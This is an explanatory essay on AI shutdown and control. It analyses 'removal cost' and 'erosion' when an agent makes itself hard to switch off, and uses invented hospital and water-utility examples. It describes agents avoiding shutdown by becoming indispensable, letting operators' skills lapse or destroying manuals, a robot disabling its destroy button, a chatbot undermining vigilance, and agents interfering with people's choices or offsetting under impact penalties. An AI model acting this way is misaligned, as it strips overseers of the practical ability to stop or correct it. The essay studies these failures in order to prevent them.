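# Penalizing AI agents for making their own shutdown costly to humans

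## Why the cost of removing an AI agent matters for control

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It might run a firm's purchasing or route a fleet of trucks. Its designers may have specified the goal badly, or the agent may be wrong about the world, so whoever deploys it normally keeps a way to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) count the ability to turn a system off among the primary tools against a misbehaving AI.

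Much of the research on shutdown examines whether an agent would interfere with its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a rational agent has a reason to, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. They argue that the right degree of uncertainty about its objective makes an agent safer in this respect. But people must also be willing to press the switch, and they can have good reasons not to. The *removal cost* of an agent is the value people can expect with it running minus the value they can expect if they shut it down now. An agent with a high removal cost may obey every instruction and still be very hard to stop. One possible remedy is to include this cost in the agent's objective, so that it scores worse whenever it makes itself harder to do without.

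### The overseer's trade-off

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models shutdown as a short sequence. The agent acts, and a human overseer who sees some of what it has done either asks it to shut down or lets it carry on. The agent then responds, and the human ends up with some *utility*, a number for how well things turned out by the human's own values. The overseer is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever stopping the agent has higher expected utility than letting it proceed, given what the overseer knows. A vigilant overseer therefore always asks for shutdown when the removal cost is below zero, and may also ask when it is not.

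A hypothetical example shows what this rule permits. A hospital uses an agent to schedule operations. Keeping the agent is worth 10 if it is sound and −200 if it has a hidden fault. The old scheduling office still exists, so switching the agent off is worth 0. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected value of keeping the agent is 10 − 210p, and the overseer should stop it once p passes about 5%. Later the hospital lets the schedulers go and cancels the old software. Stopping the agent would now mean weeks of lost operations, worth −60, so under the same rule the overseer should wait until p passes one in three. If p is 20%, the hospital now keeps running an agent that it would previously have switched off.

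The agent is still as obedient as before, and the overseer is still as alert. The overseer is also right to keep a suspect agent, because that is the better bet in the hospital's current position. Urging overseers to be braver would not help much, since the damage happened earlier, when the hospital lost its alternative to the agent.

Carey and Everitt point out that even if an agent always obeys and its overseer is always vigilant, the agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant overseer need not request a shutdown that would do serious harm. To prevent this, they add a condition called *caution*, which requires that people's expected utility with the agent shut down never fall below a neutral level.

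Real overseers may also not be vigilant enough. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may be tempted to keep benefiting from an AI when they should tell it to stop. This temptation can keep an agent running even when an honest weighing of the pros and cons favors shutdown, and it presumably grows with the benefits.

### Dependence

That people could simply switch off a misbehaving agent is, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, a natural objection to worries about dangerous AI. Officials at the British foreign ministry put the question to Sourbut, who answers it in *Can’t we just unplug it?* by setting aside an AI's motives and asking what makes any system hard to unplug. Six properties do:

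- rapidity, when a system gains power faster than people can react;
- imperceptibility, when they fail to notice its power or its harmful ends;
- robustness, when it has no single point of failure;
- dependence, when some or all of them benefit from its continued operation;
- defence, when it can act against those who try to stop it;
- expansionism, when it copies itself or grows.

A system need not have all six. Enough of any one can do.

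Dependence is the property that corresponds to removal cost. Sourbut's examples include large banks, energy production and telecoms, which other valuable things depend on. This makes them harder to remove for two reasons. The collateral damage makes removal less desirable in itself, and people whose livelihood or comfort is at risk have a reason to act against it. Sourbut thinks the second reason may matter more, since it raises the question of who "we" are in "can we unplug it?" Sourbut compares the difficulty to climate policy, where people with something to lose resist change even when the case for it is fairly clear.

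In the hospital example, a single overseer adds up all the losses from a shutdown, but those losses fall on particular patients, employees and suppliers. Two agents with the same total removal cost could differ greatly in how hard they are to remove if the losses from removing one of them fall on a small group with the standing to block the decision.

An AI agent can become hard to remove even if it isn't scheming. Developers competing for market share have an incentive to make customers dependent, and Sourbut expects the most immediate obstacles to unplugging AI to come from collateral losses, with emotional attachment perhaps as important as economic reliance. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise warns that terminating agents in high-stakes settings may be impractical because of the economic losses. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organization can keep its legal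 authority and physical access to the machines and still find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. The same analysis lists independent fallback systems, maintained human expertise, and tested transition procedures as ways to reduce the cost of removal.

Conitzer describes a case in which nobody wants to remove the agent. Under the proposal he discusses, an advanced AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and useful work is its second-best option. The AI sits in a fairly weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, and its off button is between the two. An AI capable enough to be dangerous should be able to escape the inner sandbox, and it would then press the button and shut down. But suppose the AI stays inside for a long time and helps with so many things that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. If it then works out how to reach the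 button, it will shut itself down while they still depend on it.

Conitzer thinks this could happen if the way out inherently takes a long time to find, and suggests puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. People might fall back on slightly weaker AIs, provided the damage is not too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, made escape possible, the weaker AIs might shut themselves down too. An agent that shuts itself down does the opposite of resisting, yet people still suffer the full removal cost. A bankrupt supplier or a long power failure could impose the same loss, so even people who consider resistance to shutdown far-fetched have reason to keep the cost low.

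### Decision processes and impact penalties

To penalize an agent for raising its removal cost, a designer needs a formal description of the agent's choices. The usual one in this literature is the *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in a *state*, which contains everything that bears on what may happen next. The agent picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward to expect from a state s onward:

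V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The rewards in this formula can be a person's rather than the agent's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply it to a person's goal, with a reward of 1 in states that fulfill the goal and 0 in all others. They define goals so that a person can attain each only once, so the value of a state, ignoring discounting, is the probability that the person will attain the goal from there. To measure the cost of removing an agent, we need a value function like this, which scores outcomes for people, computed once with the agent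 running and once with it off.

An *impact penalty* is a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The *baseline* is the state or course of events used for comparison. The *deviation measure* is the formula that expresses the difference from the baseline as a number, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much that number counts against the task. Many baselines rely on a *no-op*, an action that does nothing, which this literature treats as equivalent to switching the agent off for one step.

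Such penalties were first proposed to prevent side effects, and the standard example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase on the shortest path. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 for the delivery and loses 1 per move, and that the straight path takes four moves and the detour six. The straight path scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase, which the reward doesn't mention. A penalty can be added by subtracting λ for every object that ends up in a different state than if the robot had stood still. The straight path then scores 6 − 2λ, because it changes both the box and the vase, while the detour scores 4 − λ and standing still scores 0. For any λ between 2 and 4, the robot takes the detour. Above 4 it does nothing, because this crude measure also penalizes moving the box.

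Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early general form of the impact penalty, U = u − μR, where u is the ordinary goal, R the penalty and μ the weight. They worried that an AI could satisfy the goal of filtering spam by shutting down the entire internet, and that a designer who tries to rule out such readings one at a time needs a longer list of prohibitions as the AI grows more powerful. A penalty on impact itself might replace the list. They also wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty, because otherwise it might accept an enormous penalty for an even larger gain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces a line of early penalties on irreversible or large-scale changes to Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Leike and colleagues in 2017. Two later approaches, relative reachability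 and attainable utility preservation, consider what remains achievable after the agent has acted. The hope behind all this work is fairly modest. Turner writes in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that with a safe impact measure, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent with bad aims might do small bad things instead of big ones.

An AI agent's impact is different from the cost of removing it. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidate measures tracks millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the AI if their likely values differ from those in a world where nobody ever turned it on. This would detect an agent that repaints every bus in a city, even though the city would lose nothing by switching it off afterward. But an agent that becomes the sole holder of the passwords to the traffic signals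 changes only a few bytes, and switching it off could leave the city unable to control them. Whether a measure designed for side effects such as broken vases can detect this second kind of change depends heavily on the choice of baseline and deviation measure.

### How far the literature goes on removal cost

Carey and Everitt define caution formally and use it as a hard constraint. Their algorithm maximizes the agent's reward over only those policies that are obedient, cautious, and sure to keep the overseer vigilant. They concede that the constraint refers to people's true utility function, and that designers who knew that function could simply have the agent maximize it. In a single sentence, they propose two impact measures, attainable utility preservation and "future task" penalties, as ways to promote small or reversible effects without exact knowledge of what people value. Both reward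 an agent for keeping other goals or later tasks achievable. Carey and Everitt prove nothing about how closely either measure would approximate caution, and leave the question to future work.

A short search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no paper that subtracts removal cost from an agent's reward, but the search was too small to rule one out. It did find several closely related papers. For example, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a penalty meant to curb excessive reliance on AI. The penalty falls on AI-generated work that somebody detects, so it makes delegation less attractive to the person delegating but gives the AI no reason to behave differently.

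Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent from five separate objectives with strictly ordered weights. The fourth, called "caution", is a version of attainable utility preservation, which looks like the substitution Carey and Everitt had in mind. But the proof that people come out no worse than neutral in the one-step game relies on Carey and Everitt's condition for caution, not on this fourth objective. Nayebi assumes that condition separately, as a property of the game before the agent has acted. The assumption would not cover an agent that went on to make its own shutdown costly to humans.

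The closest related proposal is in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which describes an agent designed to increase people's power, meaning roughly the number of goals they can attain, measured in bits. An appendix suggests having the agent plan as if it might stop working at any step, so that it avoids policies that leave people too reliant on it. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this idea, which would work through the agent's forecasts and not through a penalty term.

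Their main analysis gives a reason to want a penalty of this kind. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. A working pause button adds one bit because it gives the person a choice, and the robot weighs that bit against the 10 the person loses by using it. If there is a real chance that the person would destroy it, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. When both power levels are high, that limit is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between them. So an agent built entirely around people's interests can have a motive to disable its buttons, because people would lose power without it.

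## Defining what people lose when the agent is shut down

The hospital in the earlier example grew reluctant to stop its scheduling agent because it had let its schedulers go. It could have grown just as reluctant if it had kept all its schedulers and the agent had become extremely good at the job. The hospital could lose the same amount by removing the agent in both cases, so we can't tell from that loss alone whether people have become worse at coping without the agent. To tell, we have to compare how the hospital would manage without the agent now with how it would manage if it had never used one.

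### Three quantities and two differences

Suppose people might shut an agent down at time t. Three quantities, all measured by people's own values, describe what they can expect from t onward.

- V_on is the value people can expect if the agent keeps running.
- V_off, the *fallback level*, is the value they can expect if they shut the agent down at t and manage in the world as it then stands.
- V_never, the *never-deployed level*, is the value they could have expected from t onward had nobody ever switched the agent on.

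Removal cost and *erosion* are differences between these:

removal cost = V_on − V_off

erosion = V_never − V_off

The never-deployed level, V_never, can differ from the level before deployment. If half the schedulers would have retired even without the agent, V_never already includes that loss, so the loss doesn't count as erosion.

Adding and subtracting V_never splits the removal cost into two parts:

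removal cost = (V_on − V_never) + (V_never − V_off) = benefit of deployment + erosion

Carey and Everitt do not make this split, but it follows from the definitions and matters for any penalty. The benefit is the reason people deploy an agent, while erosion is a loss they notice only when the agent stops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes both as one gradual process, in which people's livelihoods come to depend on automated processes, people lose the skills to take back command, and shutdown becomes prohibitively costly. The lost skills are clearly erosion, but the dependent livelihoods could be either. If people live better than they would have without the automation, shutdown only ends the benefit. If they gave up older livelihoods that they can no longer return to, part of the loss is erosion.

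Erosion resembles a standard definition of harm. Under the "counterfactual comparative" account described in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By that test, an agent that improves a service while the old staff forget their jobs has harmed nobody so far, because everyone is better off with it than without it. Erosion applies the same comparison to life after a future shutdown. Unlike the paper's measure of harm, erosion can fall below zero, which happens when an agent leaves people more capable than they were before it arrived.

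### A water utility

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure, that a water utility's pipes could run dry if its AI-enabled control system fails. They also expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

The following example of such a utility uses invented numbers. Service by human operators is worth 10 a month to water users, and the calculation covers ten months, so the never-deployed level is 100. Each row of the table describes the position after the agent has followed one of six possible policies for two years.

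| Policy | V_on | V_off | Removal cost | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: does nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A: runs the plant, operators stay trained | 130 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| B: runs the plant, operators drift away | 130 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| C: runs the plant, destroys the manuals | 130 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| D: teaches the operators better methods | 125 | 120 | 5 | −20 |
| E: gives much better service, operators stay trained | 160 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

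Under A, B and C, the agent's service is worth 13 a month. If the utility switches the agent off under A, the operators take over at their usual 10. Under B, the utility has to recruit, and service is worth 5 a month for six months before it returns to 10, for a total of 70 over the ten months. Under C, nobody reconstructs the procedures within the ten months, and service stays at 4 a month. Policy D gives up a little service while the agent runs, but the operators it has taught could deliver 12 a month by themselves.

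B and E both have a removal cost of 60. The whole amount is benefit under E, but half of it is erosion under B. A penalty on removal cost would therefore subtract the same amount from both, whatever the penalty's weight, even though only B leaves people worse off after the shutdown than if they had never had the agent.

In both cases, shutdown becomes the overseer's better choice only when bad news about the agent lowers the value of keeping it by more than 60. With the agent still running, a drop of 60 leaves people at 100 under E, where they would have been anyway, but at 70 under B.

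C's removal cost is 60 higher than A's, but its water service is no better. Nobody would choose C over A for the water, but an agent that benefited from being hard to replace might choose it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In Carey and Everitt's model of shutdown, H is the human's request, with H = 0 for a request to shut down, and S records whether the agent shuts down, with S = 0 if it does. Carey and Everitt keep the agent's response separate from S because an agent may be willing to stop but unable to, for instance if it has handed its work to other agents. U is the human's utility, and U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if the agent were shut down, given everything it had done up to then. The fallback level is the expected value of U_{S=0}, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

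In symbols, their three conditions are:

obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

vigilance: if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0

caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Here o is what the overseer has observed, and do(H = 0) means that the modeler sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what the human would have asked for. Obedience therefore covers requests that this human would never make.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the model with a chatbot that tries to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. If the chatbot steers the conversation so that the person never thinks of leaving, it undermines vigilance. If it opens a new chat window after the person tells it to stop, it violates obedience. Vigilance is a condition on the human, but the agent's policy has to ensure it with probability 1. A human who always asked for shutdown would trivially be vigilant, but a human with better information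 about the agent's plans can be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*. Their Proposition 6 states that every such policy is *beneficial*, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof is short:

1. Sort the overseer's possible observations into those after which stopping the agent is better and those after which letting it proceed is at least as good.
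2. Wherever stopping is better, a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so people get exactly what shutdown offers, E[U_{S=0} | o].
3. After every other observation, E[U | o] is at least E[U_{S=0} | o], because that is how step 1 sorted them.
4. Average over all observations. The overseer observes before the agent responds, so assuming a shutdown doesn't change how likely each observation is. The result is E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
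5. Caution puts the right-hand side at 0 or above, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The argument up to step 4 relies entirely on obedience and vigilance, which guarantee only that people do at least as well as their fallback level. If the agent has lowered that level, people are guaranteed less.

In the water utility example, suppose an inspection is equally likely to find the agent in good order, when keeping it is worth 180, or in poor order, when keeping it is worth 80. Keeping the agent is then worth 130 on average, as in policies A and B. Under A, the operators deliver 100 without the agent, so the overseer stops it after a bad inspection, and people can expect 140 overall. Under B, the operators would deliver only 70 without it, so the overseer rightly keeps the agent even after a bad inspection, and people can expect 130.

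Now suppose nine in ten inspections turn out badly. People can then expect 108 under A and 90 under B. The agent in B obeys every request and its overseer never misjudges the evidence, yet people can expect less than the 100 they would have had without the agent.

Proposition 6 concerns only expected utility, which leaves some gaps. Carey and Everitt note that a shutdown instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since the total utility would still be positive. Caution has a similar gap because it is also defined by an average. Suppose an agent trains the operators well in 60% of cases, for a fallback level of 120, and lets them gradually leave in the other 40%, for a level of 70. The average is exactly 100. If the neutral level is 100, this agent is cautious, even though there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to run the plant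 properly.

Requiring caution separately after each possible observation would close this gap, but that is a stronger condition than the paper's. Carey and Everitt's model covers a single shutdown request, and they suggest treating a longer deployment as a series of shutdown problems, one for each step, with all earlier decisions counted as the agent's early move. That would catch an agent whose average fallback level declines from year to year, but not one that takes risks with the fallback level that leave the average unchanged.

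### Caution as a hard constraint

Earlier methods for making agents accept shutdown mostly do not address removal cost. *Utility indifference*, for example, gives an agent a compensating reward when people ask it to shut down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the request. Carey and Everitt prove that the method produces a weak form of shutdown instructability under four assumptions, including that every policy open to the agent is cautious. In the water example, that would mean assuming B and C do not exist. *Causal indifference*, a later variant, has the agent prepare for both possible requests without trying to influence which one it gets. The corresponding proof makes the milder assumption that the policies this method selects are cautious, but the method does nothing to make them so.

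Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, which they number 4, imposes the condition directly:

choose the policy that maximizes E[R]

subject to: the overseer is vigilant with probability 1; P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1; and E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

R can be any task reward. If at least one policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy. The proof takes one line because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

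Suppose the neutral level is 100 and R is the value of the service while the agent runs. The constraint removes B and C, and the algorithm picks E, or A if the agent can't deliver E. So the agent isn't penalized for useful work as long as people could still cope without it. A plain penalty on what people lose when the agent is removed would lack this advantage.

A hard constraint also ignores how far a policy is above or below the threshold. A policy worth 500 with the agent on and 99 with it off would fail, even though almost anyone would accept a shortfall of 1 for that much benefit. D gets no credit for raising the fallback level to 120, because the algorithm treats everything above neutral the same. A penalty can allow small amounts of erosion for large benefits, but then somebody has to decide how much benefit justifies a given amount of erosion.

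### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a different test of whether people remain in control, called *non-obstruction*. An agent passes if switching it on leaves people no worse off for any goal in a given set. The test covers many goals because people may change their minds, or may have told the agent the wrong thing. A town that wanted cheap water might decide it cares more about the river's level. A non-obstructive agent would leave the town able to pursue the new goal at least as well as it could have without the agent. Turner regards non-obstruction as an underlying reason for wanting AI to be *corrigible*, that is, to accept correction and shutdown.

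In Carey and Everitt's version, each change of mind replaces the human's utility function and may also change how the human behaves. A policy is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after every change of mind in a given set. By their Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves the human's vigilance.

The first half of the theorem follows from the proof of Proposition 6. If the human is still vigilant after the change and the agent still obeys, steps 1 to 4 apply to the new values just as they did to the old ones. For the other half, suppose the agent would sometimes disobey. Under some possible set of values, being disobeyed is catastrophic, and for a person with those values the agent does worse than shutdown. A similar argument rules out even occasional lapses in vigilance. Carey and Everitt therefore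 require full obedience and assured vigilance.

The theorem does not mention caution. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent doesn't need to be cautious to outperform shutdown, so non-obstruction still allows it to avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The problem looks worse in the water example. On the town's original goal, policy A passes by 130 to 100, B by 130 to 70, and C by 130 to 40. The more a policy lowers the fallback level, the easier the test is to pass. Even an agent whose own service had fallen to 60 would pass if it had first pushed the fallback level down to 40.

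Turner's original comparison is with leaving the agent off from the start, which puts the never-deployed level on the other side of the inequality. The agent with a service worth 60 then fails, since people would have had 100 without it. B and C still pass, because 130 is more than 100. The conditions line up as follows:

| Condition | What it requires in the water example | Excludes B and C? |
|---|---|---|
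| Non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt's version | V_on ≥ V_off | No |
| Non-obstruction, Turner's version | V_on ≥ V_never | No |
| Caution | V_off ≥ neutral level | If the neutral level is above 70 |

Both versions of non-obstruction set a minimum for V_on. An agent can meet that minimum by keeping its service good enough, no matter how helpless people would be without it. Only a condition on V_off can prevent this, even if the agent decides for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt also study agents that shut down whenever a vigilant human would want them to, whether or not they are asked. Proving that these agents are beneficial again requires assuming caution.

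### Choosing the neutral level

Carey and Everitt describe 0 as a neutral level of utility and remark that fixing it there loses no generality, because anyone can shift a utility function until 0 marks whatever level they require. This is true of the theorem, which holds for any choice. But the choice determines which policies an agent may follow:

| Neutral level | Policies in the water example that are cautious |
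|---|---|
| 40 | All six |
| 70 | All except C |
| 100 | Idle, A, D and E |
| 110 | D only |
| 130 | None |

If the neutral level is set at 110, even an agent that does nothing breaks the rule, because people could never have reached that level by themselves. At 130, Algorithm 4 cannot return a policy. Setting the level too low allows too much harm. If neutral means only that nobody dies of thirst, an agent can strip a water utility of most of its competence and still count as cautious.

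One natural choice for the neutral level is the never-deployed level. Caution then bans erosion, at least on average, because V_off ≥ V_never is equivalent to erosion ≤ 0. Carey and Everitt do not commit to this choice. The never-deployed level differs from a fixed number whenever the world changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a drought halves the value of any service that human operators could provide. The fallback level under A and the never-deployed level both drop to 50, so erosion stays at zero, but every policy would now fail a test fixed at 100, except perhaps one that ends the drought. Or suppose that, without the agent, the utility would by now have adopted a better treatment process and reached 140. An agent that has kept the operators at their old standard passes the fixed test, although erosion has reached 40.

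Theorists of harm also have to choose a default for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines an event as harmful when it causes an outcome with less utility than some default. People may disagree about the default, which may depend on context. For example, the paper treats arguments over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as disagreements about the right default, and it considers it an advantage that the definition can express them.

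*Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm relative to a chosen default action and warns against assuming that this action must be "do nothing". In one of its medical examples, the patients who die after a treatment would have died without it, so the treatment did not harm them compared with leaving them untreated. It might still have harmed them compared with giving them a better drug that was available.

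Some of the utility's customers could likewise argue that 115 is the level to protect, because without this agent the town might have bought conventional control software worth 115. A definition of harm can leave that dispute open, but the agent's designer has to choose a number for the constraint.

### Whose loss counts

The model has one human with one utility function. Carey and Everitt stress that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. A water utility has managers, operators and several thousand households, so the choice of human can greatly change the result.

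Suppose the agent gives households the same service as before but saves the company a lot of money on wages. Its removal cost is high if measured by the company's accounts, but zero if measured by what households would lose. If the overseer is a manager who answers to the company, they will keep the agent running despite evidence of faults that would have persuaded the households to stop it. The manager may still be perfectly vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, since vigilance is defined in terms of the manager's utility.

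Adding everyone's utility together avoids this problem but creates another. An agent could retrain the operators in the main town, raising the fallback level there by 20, while letting the pumping stations in outlying villages fall into a state that only it can manage, lowering the fallback level there by 20. Total erosion would be zero, even though the villagers could no longer do without the agent. Applying the caution condition to each group separately would reveal the villagers' loss, but it would require a neutral level for every group.

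Carey and Everitt acknowledge that individual users may make harmful requests, and suggest that control through some democratic process might be better. They don't work out what caution would mean for a public that disagrees about its own losses.

### Over what period

The ten-month period in the water example was arbitrary, and the results depend on it. Under B, service recovers six months after a shutdown, so erosion reaches 30 by then and stays there, while the benefit keeps accumulating at 3 a month. Over ten months, the removal cost is 60 for B and 30 for A. Over ten years, it is 390 for B and 360 for A. Over a long period, a penalty on removal cost would therefore barely distinguish an agent that keeps the operators trained from one that lets them leave. A penalty on erosion would be 30 for B and 0 for A over either period. Discounting, like shortening the period, makes temporary disruption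 count for more relative to lasting benefits.

The measured loss also depends on the date chosen for the imagined shutdown. Suppose the agent performs so well that the utility stops taking apprentices, but the present operators all stay until they retire in eight years. If the agent were shut down this year, people would lose no more than they do under A, and the measured erosion would be zero. If it were shut down in nine years, they would lose about as much as under B, or more.

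Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns of a similar problem on a national scale. If governments or employers assume that permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people to do essential work. An agent penalized only for the current fallback level would have no incentive to avoid causing such a decline until it was well under way. The calculation therefore has to include shutdowns at later dates, as Carey and Everitt's series of shutdown problems would allow, but the forecasts this requires become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

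### Abrupt or orderly shutdown

V_off also depends on what it means for the agent to be off. Carey and Everitt observe that pulling the plug is fine for simple systems but could be dangerous for one in charge of an electricity network. They write that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

An orderly handover of this kind can hide erosion completely. Suppose shutdown at the water utility means the agent runs the plant for six more months while the company recruits, and then stops. Under B, people get 13 a month for six months and 10 a month for the remaining four, a total of 118, which is the same as under A. The total doesn't reflect the loss of the operators because the agent covers for them until the company has replaced them.

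The orderly figure may be right for a planned retirement, but it is wrong for an emergency, when people want the agent off because they suspect a fault and can't rely on it for another six months. It also doesn't describe a power failure, or Conitzer's case of an AI that finds its own off button and presses it without notice. Designers who want people to be able to act on a suspicion need the abrupt figure, which for B is 70. They could also compute the orderly figure, since a large gap between the two means that people can remove the agent only with its cooperation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats reversibility in practice, rather than a nominal right to withdraw delegation, as the relevant test of delegation.

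Legislators have run into the same ambiguity. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", but did not define a reasonable amount of time. It also required deployers to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and to test a fallback mechanism that would let them keep running the facility without the AI. The bill was meant to keep the fallback level up by placing a duty on the deployer, with no penalty on the agent.

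Lawmakers amended the bill to remove the duty to be able to switch back to human control, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, and the final text also omits the fallback requirement. The section now in force, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. Deployers develop this policy after putting the system to work, and a utility could write one without finding out whether its operators can still run the plant themselves.

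## Which world to compare with

To penalize an agent for eroding its operators' skills, a utility would have to compare how well they can run the plant without the agent now with how well they would be running it if the agent had never arrived. It can test the first by switching the agent off for a day, but it can't observe the second. Researchers who design impact penalties face a similar difficulty when they choose a baseline. They have mainly tried four: the world as it was when the agent started, the world in which nobody ever switched it on, the world in which it was present but did nothing, and the world in which it did nothing instead of taking its latest action. Their reasons for preferring one baseline to another concern side effects and apply only partly to erosion.

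### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline because a designer can just record it. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent is then penalized for those changes too. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the moving hands of a clock as an example.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested how agents respond to this in a small grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can walk through the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt, or take another route with the same number of steps. The task reward is the same either way, so any preference has to come from the penalty.

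The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes on each combination of baseline and deviation measure. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, so a poor result can't be blamed on a badly chosen weight. A score of 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the undesired behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the deviation measure, the agent scored 0 because it took the sushi away from the person. Once somebody has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and it is penalized for that loss.

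A simpler measure, based solely on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, passed the test only because the agent could never get back to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. With the two do-nothing baselines, every measure came close to a perfect score.

Krakovna and colleagues call the bad behavior *interference*. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), defines it formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effects term remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then score higher than it would by following the default policy, such as doing nothing.

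At a water utility, interference could mean stopping people from choosing to retire old methods. Suppose the operators want to replace their hand-cranked valves with safer ones, and the fallback level will drop from 100 to 90 for a year while they learn to use the new ones. If the penalty compares the fallback level with the starting state, the agent is penalized for that drop. It can avoid the penalty by talking the managers out of the change or by delaying the order, so a penalty meant to keep people in control would give it a reason to overrule them.

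### The world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they propose sending the start signal through a wire that crosses a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The AI can then estimate what the world would be like if the signal had failed. Anything that would have happened anyway, such as the replacement of the valves, is the same in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for it.

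Later papers mostly use a world in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that this differs slightly from a world without the agent, because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. At a water utility the difference could be large. If the managers send the night shift home on the day the agent arrives, and the agent then does nothing, the plant runs unattended at night until somebody notices. If nobody had bought the agent, there would still be a night shift, and only that world gives the never-deployed level. If the unattended plant is used as the baseline instead, an agent could cause a lot of erosion and still appear to have caused none.

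Either version avoids the Sushi problem, but both can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work to bring the world back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent may keep receiving a penalty for it until the episode ends after 20 steps.

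The agent scored 0 with the do-nothing baseline and the discounted form of relative reachability, which also penalizes changes that take time to reverse. It took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break. The undiscounted form avoided this when it counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so drew no penalty. When it also counted gains, the agent went back to offsetting. The starting-state baseline did not cause this problem, since the vase was intact at the start.

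Turner and colleagues found the same two failures when they varied the baseline of attainable utility preservation. Their agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. With the do-nothing baseline, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on.

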